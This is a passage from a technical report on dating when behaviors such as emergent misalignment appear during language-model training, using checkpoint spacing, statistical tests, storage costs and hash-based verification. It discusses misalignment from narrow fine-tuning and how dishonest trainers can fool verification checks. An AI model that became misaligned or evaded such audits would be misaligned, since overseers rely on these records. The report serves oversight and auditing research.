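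Some failures have no starting point that checkpoints could reveal. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed and one backed its estimate with impossible statistics. In one version, a survey of 2,400 people supposedly gave a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. Models nearly always spotted the flaw when shown that claim alone, but in the thread, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about three quarters as much as valid ones did. Pradhan and Goley report that RL with verifiable rewards made the model better at telling sound methods from inappropriate jargon but did not teach it to check the numbers. An auditor could therefore date when the model became more responsive to analytical language, but not when the failure to check began, because the model never learned to check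 in this setting.

### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Controlled fine-tuning avoids some of these problems because researchers choose the data and can save checkpoints every few steps. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested saved checkpoints from 40-step fine-tuning runs on insecure code to see whether the narrow coding skill and the broad misbehavior begin together. Seven combinations of model and random seed developed emergent misalignment. On average, models had completed 93% of their learning on the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. The last safe checkpoint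 was at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with both seeds listed, step 24 for Qwen3-235B and step 36 for the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1.

These dates are imprecise. The paper describes saving a checkpoint every 5 steps, but 8, 24 and 36 are not multiples of 5. They would fit a spacing of 4, in which case DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned between steps 8 and 12. The order of the two behaviors may also depend on how the researchers tested for them. The coding skill shows up in most answers once the model has learned it, while misaligned answers can be rare. Even if both grew from the first step, a test that requires a certain number of bad answers to detect misalignment would date it later than the coding skill. An early-stopping rule based on such a test could select a checkpoint that already gives misaligned answers at a low rate.

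Earlier research had reported a sudden shift inside the model around the onset of emergent misalignment, which would give auditors a marker to look for. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning but could not reproduce a shift that consistently predicted its onset. The model's internal representations moved back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The behavior was also highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. When one such property was standardized without changing the content, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An onset date from one fine-tuning dataset may therefore not apply to another that teaches the same thing in a different format.

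## How spacing and measurement error limit the date

Medical researchers often have to date an event that nobody observed. If a patient tests negative for HIV in March and positive in September, the infection became detectable on some unknown day in between. Statisticians call such an event interval-censored. Their formulas give the precision of an onset date for a given checkpoint spacing and number of trials per checkpoint. Unless a sentence names a paper, the worked examples in this section are new calculations from standard formulas, not published results.

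Korley (2025), in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, sets out the basic formula. Let T be the onset, L the last checkpoint that fails the test and R the first that passes. If S(t) is the probability that the onset has not happened by step t, then

P(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R).

If the behavior does not appear in any checkpoint, the onset is right-censored. The probability that it comes after the last checkpoint, L, is S(L). If the behavior is already present at the first trained checkpoint, R, the onset is left-censored, and the probability that it came by then is 1 − S(R). The onset of induction heads in BLOOM is probably left-censored.

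Averaging dates over several runs gives too early a date if it leaves out right-censored runs, which end before the skill appears. Suppose a skill has the same small chance of appearing at every step, with an average wait of 100,000 steps, and each run lasts 143,000 steps. About 24% of runs end without the skill. The average date among the other 76% is about 55,000 steps, a little over half the true average wait.

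Korley also describes the Turnbull estimator, which combines intervals of different widths without assuming a shape for S. Suppose two runs have an onset between steps 2,000 and 3,000, and a third has one between 3,000 and 4,000. A fourth run has a faulty checkpoint at step 3,000, so its onset could lie anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000. The estimator assigns two thirds of the fourth run to the earlier interval and one third to the later, the same proportions as the other three runs.

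### Error from spacing alone

If the behavior is equally likely to have appeared at any point in an interval of width D, the midpoint is off by at most D/2, and its error has a standard deviation of D/√12, or about 0.29D. The date usually reported is the first checkpoint that passes, which is late by D/2 on average and by up to D. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.58D, twice that of the midpoint.

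For Pythia after step 1,000, the midpoint between the checkpoints on either side of the onset is within 500 steps of the onset, and the error has a standard deviation of about 290 steps, or 0.6 billion tokens. For Apertus, whose checkpoints are 210 billion tokens apart, the standard deviation is about 61 billion tokens.

D is the gap between tested checkpoints, not saved ones. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested the first stage of OLMo 3 mostly at doubling intervals up to step 1,024,000. The last interval is 512,000 steps wide, or about 2.1 trillion tokens. A date set at the midpoint of that interval has a standard deviation of 0.6 trillion tokens, twice as many as in Pythia's whole training run.

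Checkpoint spacing can also hide which of two skills began first. If the skills begin g tokens apart and g is less than the spacing D, the chance that no checkpoint falls between them is 1 − g/D. For skills 15 billion tokens apart, that chance is 25% at the spacing of 20 billion tokens that Liu and colleagues state, and 70% at the 50 billion implied by their checkpoint count.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used ten logarithmically spaced checkpoints per model. In Pythia 1B, induction heads and attention sinks (heads that direct much of their attention to the start of the text) appeared together at about 6 billion tokens. According to the paper, these may be two separate transitions at finer resolution. The date may also be too late, since other studies put Pythia's induction heads at around 2 billion tokens.

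Dates from differently spaced checkpoints are also hard to compare. Billa measured the early collapse in his models' representations at 206 checkpoints for his two smallest sizes but only 76 for the next size up. He estimates that coarser sampling can move the measured lowest point by a few hundred steps, so a gap that small between two models could come from the sampling.

### Even and logarithmic spacing

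Evenly spaced checkpoints give the same error in steps throughout the run, while logarithmically spaced checkpoints, each a fixed multiple of the one before, give an error that is a constant share of the training done so far. The table compares three schedules for an onset just after step 1,000 and one just after step 100,000. The last schedule spreads 154 checkpoints, the number in Pythia, logarithmically over 143,000 steps, so each comes about 8% later than the one before.

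| Schedule | Interval width near step 1,000 | Standard deviation | Interval width near step 100,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 290 | 1,000 | 290 |
| Doubling (1, 2, 4 and so on) | 512 | 150 | 65,536 | 18,900 |
| 154 checkpoints, 8% apart | About 80 | 23 | About 8,000 | 2,300 |

The 8% schedule uses about as many checkpoints as even spacing. Its dates are about 12 times more precise near step 1,000 and 8 times less precise near step 100,000. The two schedules are equally precise at around step 12,400.

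The kind of precision that matters depends on the question. An auditor searching the training data cares about the number of batches in the interval, since 8,000 Pythia batches contain about 8 million sequences. A researcher asking whether one skill came before another may care more about the ratio of their dates, particularly early in training, when models change fast.

### When the midpoint misleads

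The midpoint formulas assume that every step in the interval is equally likely. *Towards Estimation of HIV-1 Date of Infection* tested the equivalent assumption on 350 Swedish patients, using antibody levels to estimate when each had become positive. The estimated dates fell closer to the positive test than to the last negative one. The patients came from routine testing, and some may have sought a test because they had recently been at risk, but the finding holds whether or not that explains it.

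The error from dating an event to the midpoint of an interval depends on the interval's width. *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration* used midpoints because its patients' tests were at most 120 days apart and 83 days on average, so the errors should be small. *HIV incidence declines in a rural South African population* reports that midpoint dates can severely bias annual infection rates once the intervals span a year or more.

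Early in training, the midpoint of a wide checkpoint interval can be much later than the date the behavior appeared. For Apertus, the midpoint of the first interval is 105 billion tokens. If its induction heads formed at around 2 billion tokens, as Pythia's did, the midpoint would be about 50 times the true token count. When a wide interval starts at step 0, it is better to report the interval than its midpoint.

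Midpoints can also make a suspected cause appear to come before an effect that had already begun. *Antiretroviral Therapy to Prevent HIV Acquisition in Serodiscordant Couples* had exact dates for when patients started treatment but not for when their partners became infected, and it warns that midpoint dates can misclassify such cases and understate the standard errors. Similarly, an auditor who knows the data order knows when the model trained on a document but not exactly when the behavior began. Suppose a suspicious document entered training at step 40,300 and the behavior began between steps 40,000 and 41,000. The midpoint, 40,500, puts the document first, but if every step is equally likely, there is a 30% chance that the behavior began before the model trained on the document.

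### How many trials it takes to rule a behavior out

An auditor sees only a limited number of outputs from each checkpoint, so a test can give the wrong answer about it. If a model shows a behavior at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no hits appear, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. With no hits in 300 trials, a rate of 1% is still possible. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

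Running too few trials at each checkpoint makes the estimated date too late, sometimes by more than the checkpoint spacing. Suppose a behavior abruptly starts occurring in 0.1% of trials and stays at that rate, and an auditor runs 300 trials at each checkpoint. Each test has a 26% chance of finding the behavior. On average, about three tests miss it before one finds it, so with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, the first detection comes nearly 3,000 steps later than it would with a perfect test.

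The trials also have to be independent. If an auditor samples 100 answers to each of 120 prompts and finds no hits in the 12,000 outputs, that would put the average rate on those prompts below 0.025%. But for estimating the share of all such prompts that can trigger the behavior, the sample size is 120 and the limit is 2.5%. Prompts for the same skill can also have different dates. Baherwani and colleagues found that models learned different examples of a copying task at different steps, even though they often used the same attention heads for them.

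### When the results go back and forth

A noisy test can return a sequence such as fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, which has more than one possible onset interval. Alzheimer's diagnoses can also change from visit to visit. In *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses*, Deng, Zeng and Wang (2026) use a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.55 from earlier research, meaning that a diagnosis detects 83% of real cases but also gives a positive result to 45% of people without the disease. Their method treats every interval between visits as one that could contain the onset and weights each by how well it explains all the results.

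The same reasoning works for checkpoints. Write p for the sensitivity and q for the specificity. If the onset lies between checkpoints l and l + 1, the results have probability

Π q^(1−x)(1 − q)^x for checkpoints up to l, times Π p^x(1 − p)^(1−x) for later ones,

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Take p = 0.90 and q = 0.95 for the six results above. An onset between the second and third checkpoints means that only the fourth result was wrong:

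0.95² × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.90² = 0.066.

An onset between the fourth and fifth means that only the third was wrong:

0.95² × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.90² = 0.035.

If all seven possible positions were equally likely beforehand, including before the first checkpoint and after the last, the earlier of the two leading positions has a probability of 58% and the later 30%, while the other five share 12%. Reporting only the first pass would leave out the 30% probability of the later position. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the behavior persists once it begins. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint makes independent errors less likely.

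### False alarms

Testing many checkpoints produces false alarms. If a model that never acquires the behavior has a 5% chance of passing each test, it will pass about eight of 154 tests on average, and the chance that it passes at least one is over 99.9%. The first false pass would then be taken as the acquisition date. In more than half of such cases, that date would be step 3,000 or earlier, because Pythia's first 14 checkpoints were saved by then.

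Requiring several passes in a row greatly reduces false alarms. If errors are independent, the chance of two consecutive false passes somewhere in the 154 checkpoints is about 30%, and the chance of three is about 2%. He et al. used the three-checkpoint rule to date when a probe could recognize 35 categories of words from a Pythia model's readout. The probe also had to reach at least 55% accuracy and beat its score on the untrained network by five points. They also fitted probes to shuffled labels and to matched random data, and set a threshold that 95% of these probes failed to reach. By step 512, the median accuracy in Pythia-160M was 17 percentage points above the median threshold, too large a gap to be a false alarm.

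Requiring three consecutive passes can push the date later, because if each test detects a real behavior 90% of the time, all three pass only 73% of the time. The rule also requires the behavior to last for more training steps where checkpoints are farther apart. In Pythia, three consecutive passes span 384 steps if they start at step 128 and 2,000 steps if they start at step 50,000.

Researchers can also measure the false-alarm rate directly by training models that cannot acquire the behavior. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with small transformers trained on an artificial language. He wanted to use the appearance of previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, to predict when induction heads would form. In the runs where induction heads could not form, either the text had no repetition for them to learn or the model had only one layer.

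The previous-token signal raised no false alarms in the first language. Howe then built a second language in which the previous token is useful in its own right, and the signal raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Combining the signal with a sign that the model had begun to copy eliminated these false alarms. The combined rule raised none in 33 blocked runs across both languages, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. For the second language alone, with none in ten runs, the rate could be as high as 26%. A developer with a single large training run has no blocked runs for comparison.

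### When the behavior grows gradually

Many behaviors have no single moment of onset. *Estimating the distribution of the window period for recent HIV infections* notes that two measurements bracket the moment when an antibody level crosses a threshold only if the level rises steadily and the measurements have no error. An estimate of a behavior's rate from a sample of outputs always has some error.

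Suppose the rate climbs in a straight line from 10% to 90% over 10,000 steps, or 0.8 percentage points every 100 steps. An auditor wants the date when it crosses 50% and runs n trials at a checkpoint near the crossing. The standard error of the date is the standard error of the rate divided by the slope b:

SE(date) = √(p(1 − p)/n) / b.

With 400 trials and p = 0.5, the rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. At a climb of 0.008 points per step, this gives the date a standard error of about 310 steps, so a 95% range extends about 600 steps on either side, even with a checkpoint at exactly the right place. The table compares this error with the error from a spacing of 1,000 steps, for slower and faster climbs.

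| Steps from 10% to 90% | Error from 400 trials, in steps | Error from spacing of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 290 |
| 10,000 | 310 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 3,100 | 290 |

An auditor can date a sudden change more accurately by using closer checkpoints, and a slow change by running more trials. The error from spacing equals the measurement error when the spacing is about 3.5 times the standard error of the date. Much closer spacing than that helps little if the auditor reads the date off a single checkpoint.

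Closer spacing can even make the date less accurate under a first-passage rule, because each extra checkpoint before the true crossing is another chance for sampling error to push the measured rate above 50%. With 400 new trials at each checkpoint, the first measurement above 50% comes on average about 170 steps before the true crossing if checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and about 500 steps before it if they are 10 steps apart.

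Fitting a curve through all the scores avoids this bias and uses the extra data. A straight line through ten checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart with 400 trials each, gives the crossing a standard error of about 90 steps. A hundred checkpoints with 40 trials each would give the same standard error, because the total is still 4,000 trials. Fitting helps only if the curve has roughly the right shape, and a straight line fitted through a sudden jump would place the crossing badly.

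The choice of threshold affects the date more than any of these errors. In the example, the rate passes 10% at the start of the climb, 50% after 5,000 steps and 90% after 10,000. An auditor worried about a rare but serious behavior would choose a low threshold, which could make the date thousands of steps earlier than a threshold for "usually does it" would.

### Finding the onset with few tests

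Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, especially at 3,000 trials each. Bisection, the binary search that Baherwani and colleagues used, needs far fewer tests. The auditor tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the earlier half if it passes and the later half if it fails, and repeats until one interval is left. Each test halves the possibilities, so eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints (2⁸ = 256). Even at 3,000 trials each, eight tests take 24,000 trials, fewer than the 61,600 needed to scan all 154 checkpoints at 400 trials each.

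The method works only if the behavior stays once it has appeared, and it doesn't always. Howe found that Pythia-70M partly lost its induction heads, with its best prefix-matching score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens (about step 32,000).

Suppose a behavior is present in Pythia from step 9,000 to step 49,000 (checkpoints 20 to 60) and absent afterward. Bisection starts at checkpoint 77, where the behavior is absent, so it discards all earlier checkpoints. It then tests checkpoints 116, 135, 145, 150, 152, 153 and 154, finds the behavior in none of them, and wrongly concludes that it never appeared, even though it lasted 40,000 steps.

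If a behavior comes and goes several times, bisection may find a change from fail to pass that isn't the earliest. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained small transformers on modular addition and found that runs dropped back below 95% test accuracy long after first reaching it. He therefore recorded each run's scores every 100 steps and used the first time accuracy reached 95%. Classifying each record by its accuracy at that step would have put 47 late records on the wrong side of the transition. He saved no checkpoints during the scan, but later repeated each run exactly from its seed and saved the model only at the steps he needed.

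A single wrong result also ruins a bisection, because the search then discards the half that contains the onset. With a 5% error rate per test, about a third of eight-test searches contain at least one mistake. Running more trials per test makes mistakes less likely. A compromise is to test every tenth checkpoint and the last one, then bisect within the first gap where the result changes from fail to pass. That takes about 20 tests for Pythia and misses only episodes that begin and end between two neighboring checkpoints from the first pass.

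### How to report a date

A report of an onset date needs to include enough detail for another researcher to repeat the test and judge the error. The example below is invented and uses Pythia's batch size.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | 3,000 different harmful requests, one answer to each, with the same grader at every checkpoint |
| Threshold | At least 1% harmful answers at a checkpoint and at the next two |
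| Elicitation | Plain request, no extra training |
| Interval | After step 40,000 and by step 41,000 (83.9 to 86.0 billion tokens) |
| Confidence | 0 of 3,000 harmful at step 40,000, so at most 0.1%; 62 of 3,000 at step 41,000, so 1.6% to 2.6% |
| Other checkpoints | Every tenth checkpoint before step 40,000 failed, and every tenth checkpoint after step 43,000 passed |

The percentages in the confidence row are 95% limits for each checkpoint separately. The date applies only to the run tested, since another seed can give a different date. If the behavior never appeared, the report should give the last step tested and the highest rate the trials could have missed. For example, finding no harmful answers in 300 trials at step 143,000 rules out only rates above 1%.

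A single bad checkpoint can move a date that is based on a relative threshold. Howe planned to date onset at the point where a run reached half its highest score, but outliers made this rule fail twice, once when a late outlier in a Pythia run distorted the maximum. He replaced it with fixed thresholds.

The list of tested checkpoints also has to be accurate. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list the steps they tested for GPT-2, but the entries after step 1,000 are 15,000, 20,000, 12,000, 12,000, 15,000 and 20,000. This is probably a typing error, but it means readers can't tell how wide the interval after step 1,000 is.

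Sampling error can be a small part of the uncertainty in a date. Manna and colleagues tested each type of grammatical contrast on 1,000 sentence pairs, which gives an accuracy score a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Yet their two change-point methods often gave dates thousands of training steps apart. A narrow confidence range around either date would have hidden this disagreement. A report should therefore name the dating method and also give the date from a second method if one is available.

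## A checkpoint schedule for an auditor, its cost and current practice

An auditor can test only the checkpoints that the developer kept, and the developer usually has to choose them before anyone knows which behavior will matter. The number an audit needs ranges from a single checkpoint from the right day to hundreds.

### Whether a behavior came before a decision

Suppose a company approves a model for release on June 1, and users discover a harmful behavior in August. To find out whether the model already had the behavior at approval, an auditor needs a copy of the exact version that the company approved. If the company kept only a copy from May 20, which lacks the behavior, and one from June 10, which has it, neither the auditor nor the company can prove whether the behavior came before June 1, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability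 and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it.

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to query a system, and that they often don't need access to the whole training process. That is reasonable when the question is whether a system breaks a rule today. But two models that give the same answers now may have acquired a behavior at different times, and querying the finished models can't show the difference. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice.

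### Which stage produced it

To trace a behavior to a training stage, an auditor needs the checkpoint from each stage boundary and, as Ai2's Instruct models showed, a record of which checkpoint each stage started from.

Boundary checkpoints also allow a kind of audit that does not involve running the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, subtract the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it and study the difference, Δ. They first train reference models from the same starting checkpoint, some only on compliance with harmful requests, some only on refusals and some only on harmless tasks. They then approximate the unknown difference as a mixture of the references:

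Δ ≈ a · H + b · N, with a and b at least 0,

score = a / (a + b),

where H is the average change from harmful training and N is the balanced average of the other two.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, training each for 100 steps on 100 examples and varying the share of harmful ones. The score rose with the harmful share (rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992). It was much lower when they kept the harmful requests but replaced the answers with refusals, so it reflects what the model learned to do and not just the subject of the prompts. The score varied most when few examples were harmful, and a developer's own SFT stage usually has far more than 100 examples. The method also needs a trusted copy of the model from before the stage.

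### The text in one gap

Finding the data that caused a behavior is much harder. Between two consecutive later checkpoints, Pythia trains on 1,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 2.1 billion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 12 years to read it all.

An auditor would therefore search the gap with a program. If one sequence in 1,000 concerns the subject of the behavior, the search returns about 1,000 sequences, which would take roughly 100 hours to read. Finding such sequences is only weak evidence that they caused the behavior. If the developer shuffled the corpus well, every gap contains about 1,000 of them, give or take 32, so their number would not distinguish the gap before the onset from the others.

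The data in a gap between checkpoints can point to a cause if it includes something new, such as the first copy of a particular document or the start of a new data mixture. Otherwise, the auditor has to resume training from the earlier checkpoint without the suspect sequences and see whether the behavior still appears. Xiao and Aranguri did this for a whole DPO stage. A single rerun might still mislead, because the point at which a model acquires a skill can vary with the random seed.

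The cause may also be a training setting. He and colleagues changed only the readout's learning rate across some of their small runs, so an auditor who compared two of those runs would find different dates despite identical data.

Developers also need to log the data in a form an auditor can use. *Pythia*'s developers packed documents into sequences without marking the boundaries between them. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, the second pass through the deduplicated corpus contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. A log that lists documents as well as sequences would let an auditor find every exposure to a given text.

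### A worked schedule

The schedule below is a new proposal for a model with 7 billion weights. Pretraining takes 1.4 million steps of 4.2 million tokens each, about the length of OLMo 3's first stage. Midtraining then takes 24,000 steps, and the SFT, DPO and RL stages that follow take 2,400 steps each.

| Part of training | When to save | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, start | Step 0, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 | 8 |
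| Pretraining, steps 100 to 5,000 | Every 100 steps | 50 |
| Pretraining, steps 6,000 to 100,000 | Every 1,000 steps | 95 |
| Pretraining, steps 110,000 to 1,400,000 | Every 10,000 steps | 130 |
| Midtraining | Steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, every 100 steps up to 1,000, then every 1,000 | 40 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | Every 5 steps up to 50, then every 25 | 104 per stage, 312 in all |
| Total | | 635 |

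The last checkpoint of each stage is also the first of the next. If the developer starts a stage from different weights, those need saving too, as does any version considered for release. Of the 635 checkpoints, 147 include the optimizer state and everything else needed to resume training. These are saved every 10,000 steps during pretraining and midtraining and at the end of each stage. Replaying training from the nearest earlier one can recreate any pretraining checkpoint that wasn't saved, with at most 10,000 steps of extra computation, or 0.7% of the pretraining run.

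The checkpoints are closely spaced at the start because much happens there, including the main reorganization of Pythia's readout. When He and colleagues used a probe to recognize 35 categories of words from the readout of the 160M model, accuracy on 33 of them rose most between steps 128 and 1,000, a stretch with only four Pythia checkpoints. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, a range that would contain 15 checkpoints under the proposed schedule, compared with three in Pythia.

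It's less clear how long the close spacing should last, because some early changes may come later in longer runs. The formula for induction heads depends on batch and context size, not on the length of the run. But in OLMo 2 7B, the best candidate for a readout reorganization lies between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the first stage. That result could be chance, but the same fractions would put the change between steps 14,000 and 42,000 in the example run. The schedule therefore keeps a spacing of 1,000 steps up to step 100,000.

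There is some evidence for spacing checkpoints more widely after that. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) tracked sparse-autoencoder features through training, using fewer late checkpoints because the features were changing more slowly by then. One series of models in the study has 609 checkpoints per model, spaced 100 steps apart until step 20,000 and 1,000 steps apart from then on. According to the paper, selecting checkpoints more densely can make the tracking more precise when needed.

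Although change slows on average, unexpected changes can still happen late, as when attention heads swapped roles near the end of Pythia's training. With checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, a midpoint date has a standard deviation of about 2,900 steps. That is only 0.2% of the run, but the gap between checkpoints contains 42 billion tokens, far too many to search closely. This spacing is good enough to date a late behavior, but finding its cause would require replay.

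Checkpoints are closer together again when the data, learning rate or training objective changes, because any of these changes could cause a new behavior. OLMo 2 1B's score on how-to procedures quadrupled during midtraining, but the checkpoints on either side can't show whether it rose in the first hundred steps or climbed steadily. If a setting such as weight decay or batch size changes in the middle of a stage, the midtraining pattern should restart from step 1. The end of the learning-rate warmup (the early period when the rate rises to its peak) needs no extra checkpoints if it falls in the first 5,000 steps, where checkpoints are already 100 steps apart. In Pythia, the warmup ended at step 1,430, between two checkpoints.

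Post-training needs the closest spacing because behaviors can change within a few steps. In the 40-step fine-tuning runs on insecure code, the last checkpoint before misalignment came as early as step 8. Close spacing also leaves less data to search between checkpoints. If each step uses 32 examples, a gap of 25 steps contains 800, which one person could read. RL is harder to search because the model writes its own answers during training. The developer would also have to keep those answers and their rewards.

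### Alarms and temporary copies

During the wide gaps between permanent checkpoints late in training, a developer can save temporary copies of the weights every 1,000 steps. At the next permanent checkpoint, the developer tests the model. If monitoring has raised an alarm or a test result has changed, the developer keeps the nine intermediate copies, which narrows the interval containing the change from 10,000 steps to 1,000. Otherwise the developer deletes them. This is better than saving extra checkpoints only after an alarm, because an alarm usually goes off after the change has started, when it's too late to save the model from before it.

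Alarms are unreliable, as the grokking alarm showed, so they should add checkpoints to the regular schedule without replacing any. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a similar idea in *ReplayAudit*, to detect a contractor who cheats while fine-tuning a client's model. They ranked the steps of a run by how sharply the loss changed and how far the weights moved. In 200-step runs of a 7B model, the steps ranked most unusual included 9 of the 15 where they had altered the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update.

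False alarms take comparatively little storage. Nine copies of a 7B model take 126 GB, so even if alarms went off in half of the 130 late gaps, the extra copies would take about 8 TB. A missed alarm matters more, and the permanent checkpoints and replay are meant for that case. They are also all an auditor has for a behavior that nobody thought to test for until after release.

Each saved checkpoint also needs checking. A developer could load it soon after saving and compare its loss with the logged value. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes a defect in the Pythia-1B checkpoints that did not affect the public training logs, because the logs don't come from the saved weights. The logs also need checking for gaps. The public log for Pythia-1B lacks steps 0 to 2,000, where early dating depends on it most, and the 14M and 31M models have no public logs.

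Each checkpoint file should come with its training step, its token count, its position in the data and the settings in use. He et al. did not use LLM360's Amber because its developers numbered the checkpoints from 0 to 359 instead of by training step.

### What the schedule costs

The weights of a 7B model take 14 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. A full save stores three numbers per weight, usually at 32 bits each, which takes 84 GB. Storage grows in proportion to the number of weights.

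| | 7 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 14 GB | 2 TB |
| One checkpoint with optimizer state | 84 GB | 12 TB |
| 154 checkpoints, weights only | 2.2 TB | 308 TB |
| 154 checkpoints with optimizer state | 12.9 TB | 1,850 TB |
| Proposed schedule (488 weights only, 147 with optimizer state) | 19.2 TB | 2,740 TB |

For the 7B model, the proposed schedule takes about as much space as saving only the weights every 1,000 steps of pretraining, which would take 19.6 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $380 a month. For a model with a trillion weights, it would cost about $55,000 a month, or $660,000 a year, which is a real expense but probably small next to the cost of training the model. The totals would differ for developers who use a different optimizer or lower precision.

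The 147 full saves account for nearly two thirds of the total. If the developer deleted the optimizer state after, say, a year and kept the weights at 16 bits, storage would fall to 8.9 TB for the 7B model and 1,270 TB for the larger one. Auditors could still date behaviors from the saved weights, but nobody could exactly replay the training between checkpoints.

Replay and data searches also require the training text. A log of the sequence order takes 23 GB, at eight bytes for each of the run's roughly 2.9 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens. The text takes about 24 TB at four bytes per token, more than all of the 7B model's checkpoints combined. For a trillion-weight model trained on the same text, storing the text would add less than 1% to the checkpoint storage.

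Saving can also slow down training. If a storage system writes 100 GB a second, saving a trillion-weight model takes 20 seconds for the weights alone and two minutes for the full state. Stopping training for every save in the schedule would take between seven and eight hours. Xia and colleagues reduced such delays in their fine-tuning runs by copying the state into a memory buffer and writing it to disk while training continued.

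The tests take compute too, though an auditor who uses bisection doesn't need to run them on all 635 checkpoints. Studying features across many checkpoints also takes less compute than it sounds, because each sparse autoencoder can start from the one for the previous checkpoint. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, each later autoencoder needed at most a twentieth of the training tokens that the first one did.

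### Showing that the checkpoints are genuine

A developer under investigation might replace an incriminating checkpoint. An auditor can detect this if the developer computed a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint when saving it and immediately lodged the hash with a regulator or on a public register. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different string. The auditor hashes the stored file and compares the result with the lodged hash. If the developer adds a secret random value before hashing, the hash reveals nothing about the weights, so a company can publish it without exposing its model.

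A developer can hash the checkpoint hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, called the Merkle root. With 635 checkpoints, an auditor needs only ten other hashes to confirm that a given file is included in the root. The developer has to publish the root during the run or soon after it, because a hash published after an incident shows only that the file existed by then.

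Hashes alone don't prevent a developer from leaving out a checkpoint, but an auditor can see that one is missing if the developer announces the schedule before training. The final checkpoint's hash should also match that of the released model. Otherwise, the developer could train a second, cleaner model and present its records instead.

A hash does not show that a checkpoint came from the claimed training. Xia and colleagues make this point, and their system addresses it by repeating part of the computation. The contractor records a hash for every step, periodically saves the complete training state, and seals the whole record before the auditor picks random steps to check. For each one, the auditor restores the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step and compares the result with the record. The saved state must include everything needed to resume training, including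 the state of the random-number generator.

This approach builds on proof-of-learning, which other researchers proposed in 2021. In proof-of-learning, the trainer logs intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the run and compares the results (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, *SciCheck*, 2026). Later work found that a dishonest trainer can construct logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training takes.

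Honest runs of the same computation don't match exactly, because different processors add numbers in different orders and round them differently. A verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a cheat can try to hide within that tolerance. According to *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), many checks reduce a training interval to one distance between two sets of weights, and these checks become easier to fool as the interval gets longer. Their method compares gradients in detail, with limits set from honest runs on different processors. It rejected every attack they tried, but it also wrongly rejected some honest checks (below 0.5% under fixed training settings). Xia and colleagues instead make the computation exactly repeatable, and they reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

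The chance of catching a fake depends on how much the auditor repeats. If a fraction s of the segments is fabricated and the auditor checks k segments at random, Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of finding at least one as

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, checking 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Each late segment in the proposed schedule is 10,000 steps long. Checking five would use 3.6% of pretraining's computation and give only a 41% chance of finding a fake. Shorter segments would take less computation to check but would need more full saves.

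This creates a conflict between proving that a run is genuine and dating behaviors in it. Nguyen and colleagues hash all the checkpoints from an epoch (one pass through the data) but keep only the segments drawn for checking, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Su and colleagues keep evidence only every 2,000 steps, which cuts storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with keeping it for every step. Both methods can reveal cheating but leave large gaps in the record of when a behavior began. To date behaviors, a developer would also have to keep the checkpoints in the dating schedule.

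None of these systems has been demonstrated on the pretraining of a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with at most 500,000 weights, and the other two teams studied the fine-tuning or post-training of existing models. The systems also require the parties to agree on the training in advance. Xia and colleagues' system does not cover harmful data that the client and contractor both committed to using, so a run can pass every check and still produce a dangerous model.

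### What the EU code requires

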